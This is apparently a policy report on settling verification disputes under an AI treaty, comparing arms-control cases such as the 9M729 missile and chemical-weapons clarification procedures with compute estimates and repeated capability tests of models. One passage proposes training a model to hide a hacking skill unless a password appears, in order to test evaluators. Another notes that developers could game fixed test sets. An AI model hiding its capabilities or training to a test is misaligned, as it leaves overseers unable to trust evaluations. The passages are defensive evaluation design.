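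On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry invited journalists and foreign military attachés to an exhibition hall near Moscow and showed them a launcher and the launch canister of the 9M729 missile. A general said the missile could fly at most 480 kilometres, ten less than the older 9M728, and attributed the difference partly to a heavier warhead.

The United States had declined to attend, and it rejected the display as proof. Observers could not tell from a canister how much fuel the missile held or how efficiently its engine burned it, so they could not confirm that its range was 20 kilometres below the limit. Russia had also chosen what to exhibit, so nobody could confirm that the missile on display was the type flown in the disputed tests. American officials said the missile had already flown more than 500 kilometres and that Russia had to destroy it under verification.

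On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. A better exhibition might not have saved the treaty, because President Trump had announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave, and his officials were also worried about Chinese missiles, which the treaty did not restrict.

Russia complained in turn that the United States had installed a land-based version of the Mk 41, a naval launcher that can fire cruise missiles, at a missile-defence site in Romania. Washington replied that the Romanian system lacked the software and other equipment needed to fire cruise missiles. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States used a Mk 41 to launch a cruise missile from the ground in California. The test showed how much the American defence had depended on equipment that was invisible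 from outside, though it did not prove that the Romanian launchers had been illegal. In October 2020, more than a year after the treaty ended, Russia proposed mutual inspections covering these launchers and its own 9M729s in Kaliningrad.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear verification systems had detected every known attempt at a serious violation, including the development of a banned type of missile, though any undetected attempts would be missing from that record. In the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, detection was easier than resolving the disagreement. The United States was convinced by 2014 that Russia had committed a violation, but five years later it still had no procedure that could oblige Russia to accept the finding or disprove it.

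A more useful inspection would have let American engineers select a missile from an operational unit, weigh it, measure its fuel tank and examine its engine, so that they could calculate its maximum range. A demonstration flight would have been weaker evidence, because Russia could have loaded less fuel.

### The Backfire bomber

In the talks on SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether the Soviet Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was a heavy bomber. If it was, every Backfire would count towards the Soviet total. The aircraft was smaller than the bombers that plainly had intercontinental range, and Moscow described it as a medium-range aircraft for use around Europe and at sea. American critics replied that it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air, or flew one way and landed in Cuba.

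American intelligence agencies disagreed about the aircraft's range, but a better estimate would not have settled the dispute. Almost any bomber can cross an ocean with enough refueling in flight, so the negotiators had to decide which kind of mission counted.

The United States and the Soviet Union left the Soviet Backfire bomber out of the total limited by SALT II. In June 1979 Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft the ability to strike the United States, by in-flight refuelling or any other means, and would not increase its production rate. Brezhnev confirmed that the rate was no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to the treaty.

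Many senators thought the promise inadequate, and SALT II never entered into force, although both sides complied with it until 1986, according to the US Department of Defense. Still, the negotiators of the 1991 START treaty again left the Backfire out of the main limits, and the Soviet Union again promised not to give it intercontinental range and capped the number it would deploy. The written assurances worked because the Americans could check some of what the Soviets had promised. American satellite images showed how many aircraft were on runways, and a bomber that refuels in the air needs a probe and a fleet of tankers, both of which are hard to hide.

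### How far a model resembles a bomb or a missile

At Semipalatinsk the accuser took measurements with its own instruments and compared its result with the other side's. At the Moscow exhibition Russia chose what to display and announced the missile's range itself. The politics also differed, so two cases cannot prove that the procedure decided the outcome. But visitors could not have learned the missile's range from its canister, even if they wanted to believe Russia. State A would face much the same problem if an AI developer offered a guided tour of a data centre, or a demonstration of its model on questions the developer had picked.

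Training computation is the closest equivalent in AI to the yield of a nuclear test. A finished training run used a definite number of operations, but outsiders have to infer that number with constants, such as utilisation, that may be wrong for the site. At the suspicious site with 20,000 chips, A assumed 40 per cent utilisation and estimated 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If B's engineers achieve only 25 per cent, the true figure is 3.9 × 10²⁵, below that treaty's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. A has then repeated the Nevada mistake of using a constant that was wrong for the site, and has accused B of a violation over a lawful run.

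The two states could calibrate for this as the superpowers did. Each would carry out a training run of known size in its own data centre while the other's technicians recorded power use and counted the operations. But B's software will change after the visitors leave, unlike the geology of Kazakhstan. B could also run its chips inefficiently during the calibration, so that A would underestimate every later run. The parties would have to repeat the calibration, preferably on workloads that B had not chosen.

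Capability is more like a missile's range. Both are maximums, so one weak performance does not rule out a stronger one. A missile that flies 480 kilometres may have had fuel left, and a model with a low score may do better with other prompts. But engineers can calculate an upper limit on a missile's range from its fuel, weight and engine, while nobody can yet calculate the highest score a model could reach from its file size or the computation used to train it.

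Unlike the yield of a past explosion, a model's capability can also change after it is measured, because a developer can improve a finished model with new tools or a little more training. The Backfire's refuelling raised a similar problem, and B could likewise promise not to upgrade a model that falls just below the threshold. A would find that promise much harder to check, because connecting a model to new software doesn't require anything as visible as a tanker fleet.

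Joint calibration could still remove some disagreement about test scores. Before any dispute arose, the two states' institutes could test the same openly published models and see whether one institute consistently got higher scores. If it did, they could look for the reason or agree on a correction. It is uncertain how well that correction would apply to the disputed model. Sykes (1991) found in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* that estimating yields from the first-arriving seismic waves to better than a factor of 1.4 required dividing a single Soviet testing area into three parts with different corrections. Models from different laboratories probably differ more than neighbouring areas of rock do, and the same prompts may elicit the best performance from one model but not from another.

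*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, suggests that states might avoid the difficulty of verifying software by limiting computing hardware or features that outsiders can observe. A computation threshold takes this approach, though it measures capability only indirectly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty made the same compromise by limiting an explosion's yield, which is a poor indicator of how advanced the weapon is.

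## Requests for clarification and referral to an executive council

When the United States accused Russia of violating the missile treaty, the only forum was a commission in which the two governments repeated their positions. Treaties with many members usually let the accuser involve other states. The accuser first asks the accused state for an explanation and, if the answer is inadequate, takes the matter to an executive council, the small body of member states that makes decisions between full conferences.

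The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the most detailed procedures of this kind. The convention has 193 parties, and its treaty organization, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, has a 41-member executive council. MIRI's draft AI agreement borrows from the convention.

### From a private question to a special conference

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* offers the accuser six steps, each more formal than the last:

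1. A asks B directly. Within 10 days B must send enough information to answer the doubt, and explain how it does so.
2. A asks the council to obtain an answer. The council forwards the request within 24 hours, B again has 10 days, and the council passes the answer to A within another 24 hours.
3. If A finds the answer inadequate, it can have the council ask B for more.
4. To get that further answer, the council may have the director-general set up a group of experts, from the secretariat's staff or from outside. They examine the available information and report the facts to the council.
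5. If A is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the council, in which A and B may take part even if they are not members. The council may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.
6. If the doubt remains 60 days after A went to the council, or is urgent, A can request a special conference of all the parties. A third of them, currently 65, must support the request.

State A can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site, without going through these steps, though the treaty urges states to try consultation first whenever possible. The two states can also arrange a visit between themselves. State B can ask the council to clear up a suspicion about its own conduct, which might be useful if there are rumours about one of its laboratories but no other state has made a formal complaint.

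A state can keep its request for clarification private only if it asks the other state directly, because the council must tell every party about any request it receives. Asking privately makes sense when the evidence is weak, but it also warns the other state, which then has ten days to delete training logs or move chips. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by requiring that state to preserve its records from the moment it receives the question.

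The first exchange through the council takes at most 12 days. After that, the article sets no deadline for B's second answer or for the experts' report, so B can delay without missing one. These paragraphs also give the experts no right to enter a site, and in an AI case the same wording would give them no right to test a model. If B sent only a denial, the experts would have only that and whatever evidence A was willing to share.

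Experts also need a question they can answer. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes fact-finding as translating a legal and political question into technical ones, which investigators answer using accepted methods with known margins of error. Trapp, a chemist, advised the convention's negotiators and worked in the OPCW's secretariat for 13 years. In a coverage dispute, the council could ask the experts how many operations a training run used, but should not ask them whether B is an honest member of the treaty.

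### The faster timetable in MIRI's draft

Under Article XI of MIRI's draft, the complaining state notifies the other state, the director-general and the executive council at the same time, so there is no private stage. The other state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. Scher and colleagues halved that because digital developments can spread so quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

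If state B's answer does not resolve the matter, state A can ask the council to help settle it and request a challenge inspection. The council may have the technical body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make state B give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions, which can include military force.

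The shorter deadline makes sense for a training run that is still under way. Under the central assumptions, the suspicious site with 20,000 chips would perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP a day. In five days B would add 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit in MIRI's draft. B would exceed the looser threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after about 72 days. If A went to the council two weeks into the run and then had to wait 60 days to request a special conference, the conference would meet too late to stop B from exceeding that threshold.

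The draft's deadlines cover only B's first reply, so the council has no deadline for deciding. A cannot appeal to a conference of all the parties. Scher and colleagues hope that the process will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they take protective actions, but there will be no ruling if the council cannot agree. The draft allows a state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project to act before the council rules, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

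The draft also doesn't say what a clarification must contain, whereas the chemical treaty requires enough information to answer the doubt. An AI treaty could be more exact and require, for a disputed training run, the chip register, the logs and B's own calculation of the FLOP. If B is a third state, it might be reluctant to hand these over even in confidence, because the technical body has to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

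### The Navalny questions

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill in Siberia in August 2020, and five laboratories later found evidence of a nerve agent in his samples. Western governments identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of poisons the Soviet Union developed. Russia was the first to invoke the clarification procedure. That September, it gave Germany, where Navalny was being treated, ten days to hand over test results and samples, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*.

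On 5 October 2021 Britain, on behalf of 45 states, asked Russia four questions under the same paragraph: what it had done about the incident, what its investigations had found, what it would do next, and how its planned cooperation with the OPCW was going. Meier and Kelle (2021) considered this the least confrontational approach available. The 45 states had suggested that Russia might have failed to enforce its own laws against chemical weapons, but had not accused it of using one, so Russia could cooperate without admitting to an attack.

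Two days later, Russia instead submitted a 235-page document that included news articles and diplomatic correspondence, some of it previously confidential. It also put its own questions to Germany, France, Sweden and Britain, which replied on 18 October. The Russian Federation (2021) acknowledged that they had met the deadline but called their answers "bereft of substance". In November, the United Kingdom (2021) told the OPCW's annual conference that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions". Both sides then submitted further requests, according to Jakob in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*.

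The deadline produced prompt replies from both sides, but neither accepted the other's answers. The treaty requires sufficient information, but at this first stage only the two sides can judge whether an answer is sufficient. Russia could use the procedure as easily as its accusers could, and its own questions made the exchange look like a dispute between equals. An accused state in an AI dispute could do the same by demanding the accuser's intelligence, test prompts or training records before answering.

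The 45 states could have gone to the council next. Meier and Kelle worried that escalation might push Russia out of the treaty, but they thought that lingering doubts about a Novichok programme would undermine trust in the treaty.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that someone had poisoned him there with epibatidine, a toxin found in dart frogs. This time they asked the executive council to obtain clarification from Russia. OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) dates the note accompanying the request to 5 March. The council's chairperson circulated Russia's reply eight days later, so Russia again answered within the time limit.

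Russia's position in this case resembles an argument that a model falls outside a treaty's definition. According to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, Russia denied any poisoning and also argued that the OPCW could not consider the matter because the convention does not cover epibatidine. The convention lists chemicals subject to routine checks, but as Trapp explains, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a forbidden purpose, whether or not it is listed. Russia's legal argument therefore looks weak. But a group of experts could only report facts, such as whether the samples contained epibatidine, and the states would still need someone to rule on the definition.

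The Czech Republic (2026) supported the request, arguing that the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia and that its presence had no innocent explanation. Russia wanted to see the evidence, and Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman who promised to comment once there were laboratory results and chemical formulas. The five governments faced a version of the disclosure dilemma, because the data that could convince other states might also show Russia how they had detected the poison.

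### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a simpler procedure and no inspectorate. Under Article V the parties consult one another, and under Article VI a party can take a complaint to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. At the first formal meeting under Article V, in 1997, Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft. The chairman reported that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed.

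In 2022, during its invasion of Ukraine, Russia alleged that laboratories there were carrying out military biological work with American support. The US Defense Department had funded Ukrainian laboratories, but both governments said the funding was for public health and safety. The parties discussed the allegations in Geneva in August and September, but Russia rejected the American and Ukrainian answers and the meeting ended without consensus.

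Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed an investigation by a commission of the council's 15 members. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member, so this one would have failed even without the three vetoes.

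UN disarmament officials had said that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate the claims. The vote showed that Russia had persuaded very few governments, but it added no technical evidence about the laboratories. Russia could still say that its opponents had blocked an inquiry, while Ukraine and the United States had no inspection report that cleared them.

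The ten states that abstained included Albania and Norway, both American allies in NATO, as well as neutral states. A state may abstain because it is undecided, because it dislikes the proposal but not enough to vote against it, or because it doesn't want to offend either side. Any of these is likely in a dispute between major AI powers, so how the treaty treats abstentions could decide the case.

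### Approval, blocking and consensus

Most decisions of substance in the chemical weapons council need the votes of two-thirds of all its members, which is 28 of 41. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. In July 2020 the council condemned Syria for using chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions (Arms Control Law, *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2020). The decision would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

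In the full conference, only votes for and against count. In June 2018 a special conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's secretariat identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal won 77 per cent of the votes cast, well above the required two-thirds. If the requirement had been two-thirds of the 152 states attending, it would have needed 102 votes.

The chemical treaty reverses the usual rule for challenge inspections. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members, 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accusing and accused states cannot vote. If both have seats on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection.

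Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, an on-site inspection needs 30 votes from a 51-member council. The two parties to the dispute may vote if they are members. Abstentions help the accused state because they don't count towards the 30 votes. They help the accuser under the chemical treaty, where an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to block it.

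Two versions of MIRI's AI agreement have different rules for approving inspections. The November 2025 draft requires consensus between the council's two initial members for a challenge inspection. An earlier version was published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Article III would create a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected members. A majority could approve an inspection, and no member would have a veto.

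Suppose that on each of the larger councils about a third of the members support A, a quarter support B, and the rest are neutral. A and B both have seats. The table shows how many neutral votes A would need.

| Decision | Rule | A's side / B's side / neutral | Neutral votes A needs | If all neutrals abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty: inspection | 31 of 41 to stop it | 13 / 9 / 17, without A and B | 0 | Goes ahead |
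| Chemical treaty: finding of a violation | 28 of 41 | 14 / 10 / 17 | 14 | Fails |
| Test ban treaty: inspection | 30 of 51 | 17 / 13 / 21 | 13 | Fails |
| Book version: inspection | Majority of 15 | 5 / 4 / 6 | 3, for a majority of all members | Unclear |
| November draft: inspection in the US or China | Consensus of 2 | 1 / 1 / 0 | No number is enough | Fails |

Under the chemical treaty, B could not stop the inspection even if every neutral state voted with it, because it would have only 26 of the 31 votes needed. If the two blocs swapped sizes, B and the neutrals would have 30 votes, still one short. But after the inspection, A would need 14 of the 17 neutrals to obtain a formal finding against B. A could therefore easily get inspectors into a data centre but fail to get the council to declare that the model they found was covered.

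The article in the book version requires a majority to approve an inspection but leaves unclear whether that means a majority of all members or of those voting. This could decide a case. If all six neutrals abstained, A would win 5 to 4 among those voting but fall three votes short of a majority of all members. The negotiators would need to settle this before the first complaint.

Under the November draft, the United States or China can block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's. A finding of a violation also requires consensus, so either country can block one. The veto extends to reviews of protective actions, so if either country bombed a data centre on weak evidence, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified.

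Scher and colleagues give the United States and China a veto in the council because they think the agreement would be unworkable without both, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their security. Both countries would also run their own verification and have inspectors at declared training runs, so each would still have information about the other's activities if a veto blocked the council. But neither could send inspectors to a suspected secret site in the other country without that country's consent, and disputes over such sites are the most likely to endanger the agreement. The United States, China and Russia all accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an accused state has no vote on stopping an inspection, so major powers will sign a treaty without this kind of veto. That rule is untested, however, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection.

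The blocking rule makes it hard to shield a guilty state from investigation, but it also leaves innocent states more exposed to harassment, as Russia's complaint about Ukraine illustrates. Suppose the Security Council had needed three-quarters of its members, or 12 of 15, to stop the proposed investigation, and had excluded Russia and the United States from the vote. Only Britain and France would have voted to stop it, and the investigation would have gone ahead with the support of one country besides Russia. Some of the ten abstainers might have voted differently if abstaining had meant letting it proceed. In an AI dispute, such harassment could include inspecting a rival's most valuable technology.

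The council's voting rules could therefore depend on what it is deciding. A request for logs or a repeated test places relatively little burden on an honest state, so it could proceed unless a large majority voted to stop it. Sanctions or the surrender of hardware should go ahead only with broad support. The accused state should not vote in either case.

### What diplomats can settle

Unlike technical staff, the governments on a council can impose sanctions, offer help or accept a compromise. B may also give way more readily to a broad group of states than to a finding by foreign engineers.

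Councils can also use discretion. By 2010, the United States and Russia would clearly miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, a serious breach of a central obligation. After more than a year of negotiation, the parties agreed that the two countries would continue the destruction under extra reporting and inspection, with new target dates. The decision used the word "compliance" only twice, both in its preamble. Trapp regards this as a success because it kept the two states cooperating without treating the missed deadline as normal.

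At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations required by the Chemical Weapons Convention were missing, often because governments lacked the staff or laws to prepare them. The secretariat sent reminders and offered technical help, and the organization avoided calling the states violators. The officials administering an AI treaty would need to be similarly patient with honest failures to declare a model.

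In both examples, though, the states concerned accepted that the weapons still existed and that the declarations were missing, and the remaining question was what to do. The council did much worse when Syria denied using chemical weapons. In 2017 a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia and Iran put forward a draft decision questioning the investigation, the United States and three other countries proposed one accepting its conclusion, and the council adopted neither.

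The OPCW's Executive Council was slow because, for roughly its first 15 years, it decided almost everything by consensus and put off matters on which members disagreed. Trapp cites another observer who called this a "culture of deferral". Voting later allowed the council to act, as it did against Syria in 2020, but also made the divisions between blocs more visible. Russia has since lost three consecutive elections for a council seat, according to the Ukrainian foreign minister's remarks in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*. Russia's absence removes a hostile vote, but it may also give Moscow less reason to respect the council's decisions. An AI council without the United States or China would have the same problem on a larger scale.

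Diplomats are also poorly equipped to judge technical evidence. If B's laboratory and A's institute get different scores for the same model, a council vote can show which government has more support, but not which test was better. A group of experts could help, but under the chemical treaty the council decides whether to ask for one. An AI treaty could require such a group once A rejected B's first answer, and give the experts access to the logs and the model.

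The Khan Shaykhun case suggests that even a detailed technical report may not persuade a divided council. The treaty could go further and let the experts' finding stand unless a large majority rejected it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with requests for inspections. State B would then need the support of most neutral states, not just a few allies, to overturn the finding.

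## Second-opinion testing of the disputed model

Another test might settle a conflict between two test scores when a council vote cannot. In second-opinion testing, a body other than the one that produced the disputed result repeats the agreed evaluation (the test that the parties accepted in advance). One of the states requests it, the secretariat appoints the testers, and state B gives them access to the model. Their scores then determine the ruling under a rule fixed beforehand.

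Second-opinion testing makes sense only if the treaty relies on test results. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would rely on them, but MIRI's draft would not. Chemical weapons inspectors and anti-doping officials have repeated disputed tests for decades.

### How laboratories check a disputed sample

When inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention send a sample away, at least two approved laboratories must analyse it. The inspected state may keep a portion for its own analysis. The secretariat sends blank and control samples along with the real one, all labelled with code numbers so the chemists don't know which is which.

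A laboratory gets onto the list by passing proficiency tests. The OPCW sends samples containing traces of undisclosed chemicals, and the laboratory has 15 days to identify them. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails outright. To stay on the list, it has to take a test every year and score at least two As and a B in its last three tests. American, Russian and Chinese laboratories have all qualified.

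UN inspectors used this system after the sarin attack on Ghouta, in Syria, in August 2013. They divided their samples among laboratories in Finland, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, with two laboratories testing each type of sample, and published the results side by side. In some soil and dust samples one laboratory found traces that the other missed, but the laboratories agreed that sarin had poisoned the victims.

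Anti-doping officials split an athlete's urine into an A bottle and a B bottle and seal both. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in A, the athlete can have the laboratory test B and can attend. If B does not confirm the finding, the case is dropped. The second test can therefore clear an athlete who was wrongly accused, but it cannot catch a violation that the first test missed. The same laboratory also normally tests both bottles, which would reveal a mix-up but not a flaw in its method. The chemical rule is therefore a better model for a coverage dispute.

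Splitting a sample is easier with AI, since copies of a model are identical and never run out. But a model's score depends a good deal on how well the tester prompts it, whereas the amount of sarin in a soil sample is the same whoever tests it. Proficiency tests would therefore matter even more than they do for chemical laboratories. The secretariat could take an openly published model, train it to hide a hacking skill unless the prompt contains a password, and see which institutes can bring out the skill without the password. It could also send them a version that never had the skill, to catch institutes that overstate what they find.

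### American and British tests of Chinese models

Governments already test foreign models without a treaty and often without the developer's help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

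The evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is closer to a coverage dispute, because the developer and the foreign tester reached different conclusions. DeepSeek's own data implied that the model was about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. The difference came from the choice of tests, not from the score on any one test. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to check that it was running the model correctly. DeepSeek had reported benchmarks on which V4 did well, and CAISI added others, including PortBench, an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages. V4 scored 44 per cent on PortBench, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

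An evaluation whose tasks both sides had accepted would remove this kind of disagreement. A treaty could also require every tester to choose its benchmarks before seeing any results, as CAISI did. China would still have reason to distrust CAISI. MeriTalk quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, praising the 2025 report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and nobody in China can check a benchmark that CAISI keeps private.

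Two governments separately tested the next major Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reached the same conclusion using 70 short hacking tasks. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. If a treaty had set its threshold at Opus 4.6's level, GLM-5.2 would have met it on the short tasks but not in the simulated attack. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that some private researchers put GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's much stronger Mythos model at certain kinds of bug-finding.

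The two institutes then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's release and before the date on which Moonshot had promised to publish its weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the full attack in one attempt in ten.

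The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability was less certain than usual. They put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 24 per cent, while CAISI's report two weeks earlier had put it at 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference. It wouldn't matter for most purposes, but if a treaty set its threshold at 23 per cent, the two scores would fall on opposite sides of it.

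Britain published its latest test on 8 December. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, from October, matched the American model, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. A ruling that Kimi K3 fell below a threshold in July would have needed repeating within months for K3.1 Pro, even though Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further.

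### China's responses

Chinese institutions have mostly responded with their own metrics. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This cannot confirm or refute CAISI's eight-month figure, because a small difference in scores may take a long time to close. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have also begun building a state-led safety benchmark.

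Some reactions have been more hostile. The news site Huxiu, in *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published a translation of an American think tank's proposal that the US government publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release. The introduction to the translation describes the alleged threats as material for lobbying Washington to suppress Chinese AI.

A second tester may also find no earlier result to check. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found a published safety result for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. A treaty with a capability threshold would have to require developers to record the agreed evaluation, including the prompts and settings, so that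 a second tester could repeat it and compare the results.

### Joint testing exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in 2024, has tried something closer to a shared procedure. In its first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The evaluations covered academic knowledge, several languages, and whether the model invented facts that were not in a text it was given. The testers found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results.

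A second exercise tested two openly published models in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Much of the disagreement was over grading. The testers used another AI model to grade the answers and had people review its grades. The reviewers did not always agree with the model, and how much they differed varied by language. In a third exercise, in 2025, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led the work on hacking. They focused on how to run such tests, because choices about tools, number of attempts and length of run affect an agent more than a chatbot.

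In each exercise, the participants knew which model they were testing, could talk to one another and had no stake in the result. China is not a member of the network, which renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The exercises show that friendly institutes can find out why their scores differ, which is a large part of the work in a coverage dispute. Nobody has yet tried this between rivals.

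### The terms of a repeat test

Both states should be able to ask for a repeat test. A may think B's laboratory did a poor job, and B may want to clear itself after a bad result from A's. Testing is cheap compared with an inspection. UK AISI estimates that one run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten runs would cost less than $1,000, plus the time of skilled staff. The main reason to limit requests is that every test exposes the questions and takes up the developer's time.

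The secretariat could choose two institutes from an approved list to run the second test, excluding any from A, B and their close allies. Very few institutes might then be eligible. The American and British institutes have done much of the published work, and neither would look neutral in a dispute between the United States and China. A treaty organization could train its own testers, but it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

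The result can depend on which version of the model is tested. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. That is a sensible precaution, but testing the published version reveals little about the earlier one. The treaty should therefore require tests of the most capable version that existed on the date of the complaint and of any later version. The software setup can also affect the result. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed 8-bit format because Z.ai seemed to use that format for its own customers, and it checked two of Z.ai's results to make sure that compression had not noticeably weakened the model.

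Testers also need the model's safeguards disabled. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and a treaty about capability covers what a model can do. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer filters switched off, which required the companies' cooperation. B would have to give the appointed testers the same access.

The protocol then has to specify how much elicitation testers do: which tools they use, how many attempts and tokens the model gets, and whether they may train it further. On mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, though the prompt did little more than specify the answer format. Britain's institute made no special effort to tune its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. If A claims a higher score than B,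 A should hand over the prompts and tools that produced it, and no score should count unless someone else can reproduce it.

### Sampling error near a threshold

Suppose a treaty covers any model that can solve at least 50 per cent of a certain kind of hacking task. One tester tries 100 tasks and gets 46 per cent. Another tries a different 100 and gets 55. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is

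√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score near 50 per cent on 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points, and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points. The score of 46 is therefore compatible with a true rate from 36 to 56, and the score of 55 with a rate from 45 to 65, so either could come from a model on either side of the line. The 9-point gap does not mean that either tester made a mistake, because two such scores can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance.

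Reducing the margin of error to 4 points takes about 600 tasks (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.04²), and reducing it to 2 points takes 2,400. Writing that many good tasks is hard. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent with a standard error of 4.5 points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 33 to 51 per cent. The range is wider when there are few runs. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the network attack, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to 44 per cent.

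These margins assume the tasks are a sample from a much larger range of hacking work. A treaty could instead define the threshold as a score on one fixed set, and then only the variation between runs would matter. If the model always solved 40 of 100 tasks, never solved another 40, and solved the other 20 half the time, the margin would be about 4.4 points on a single run and 1.4 on the average of ten. Two testers using the same method would get scores 9 points apart less than once in 200 tries, so scores of 46 and 55 would be good evidence that their methods differed. However, B can train on a fixed set once the questions leak.

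### Turning two scores into a ruling

The treaty could require averaging the two scores, taking the higher one, calling in a third tester and following the majority, or leaving the dispute undecided for now if the result falls within a buffer zone around the threshold. The table compares these rules for a model that would solve 45 per cent of all possible tasks, and so should be exempt, and for one that would solve 55 per cent, and so should be covered. Each tester uses 100 new tasks, and all are equally good at elicitation.

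| Rule | Ruling on 46% and 55% | Chance of covering the 45% model | Chance of exempting the 55% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test only | Depends on the tester | 16% | 16% |
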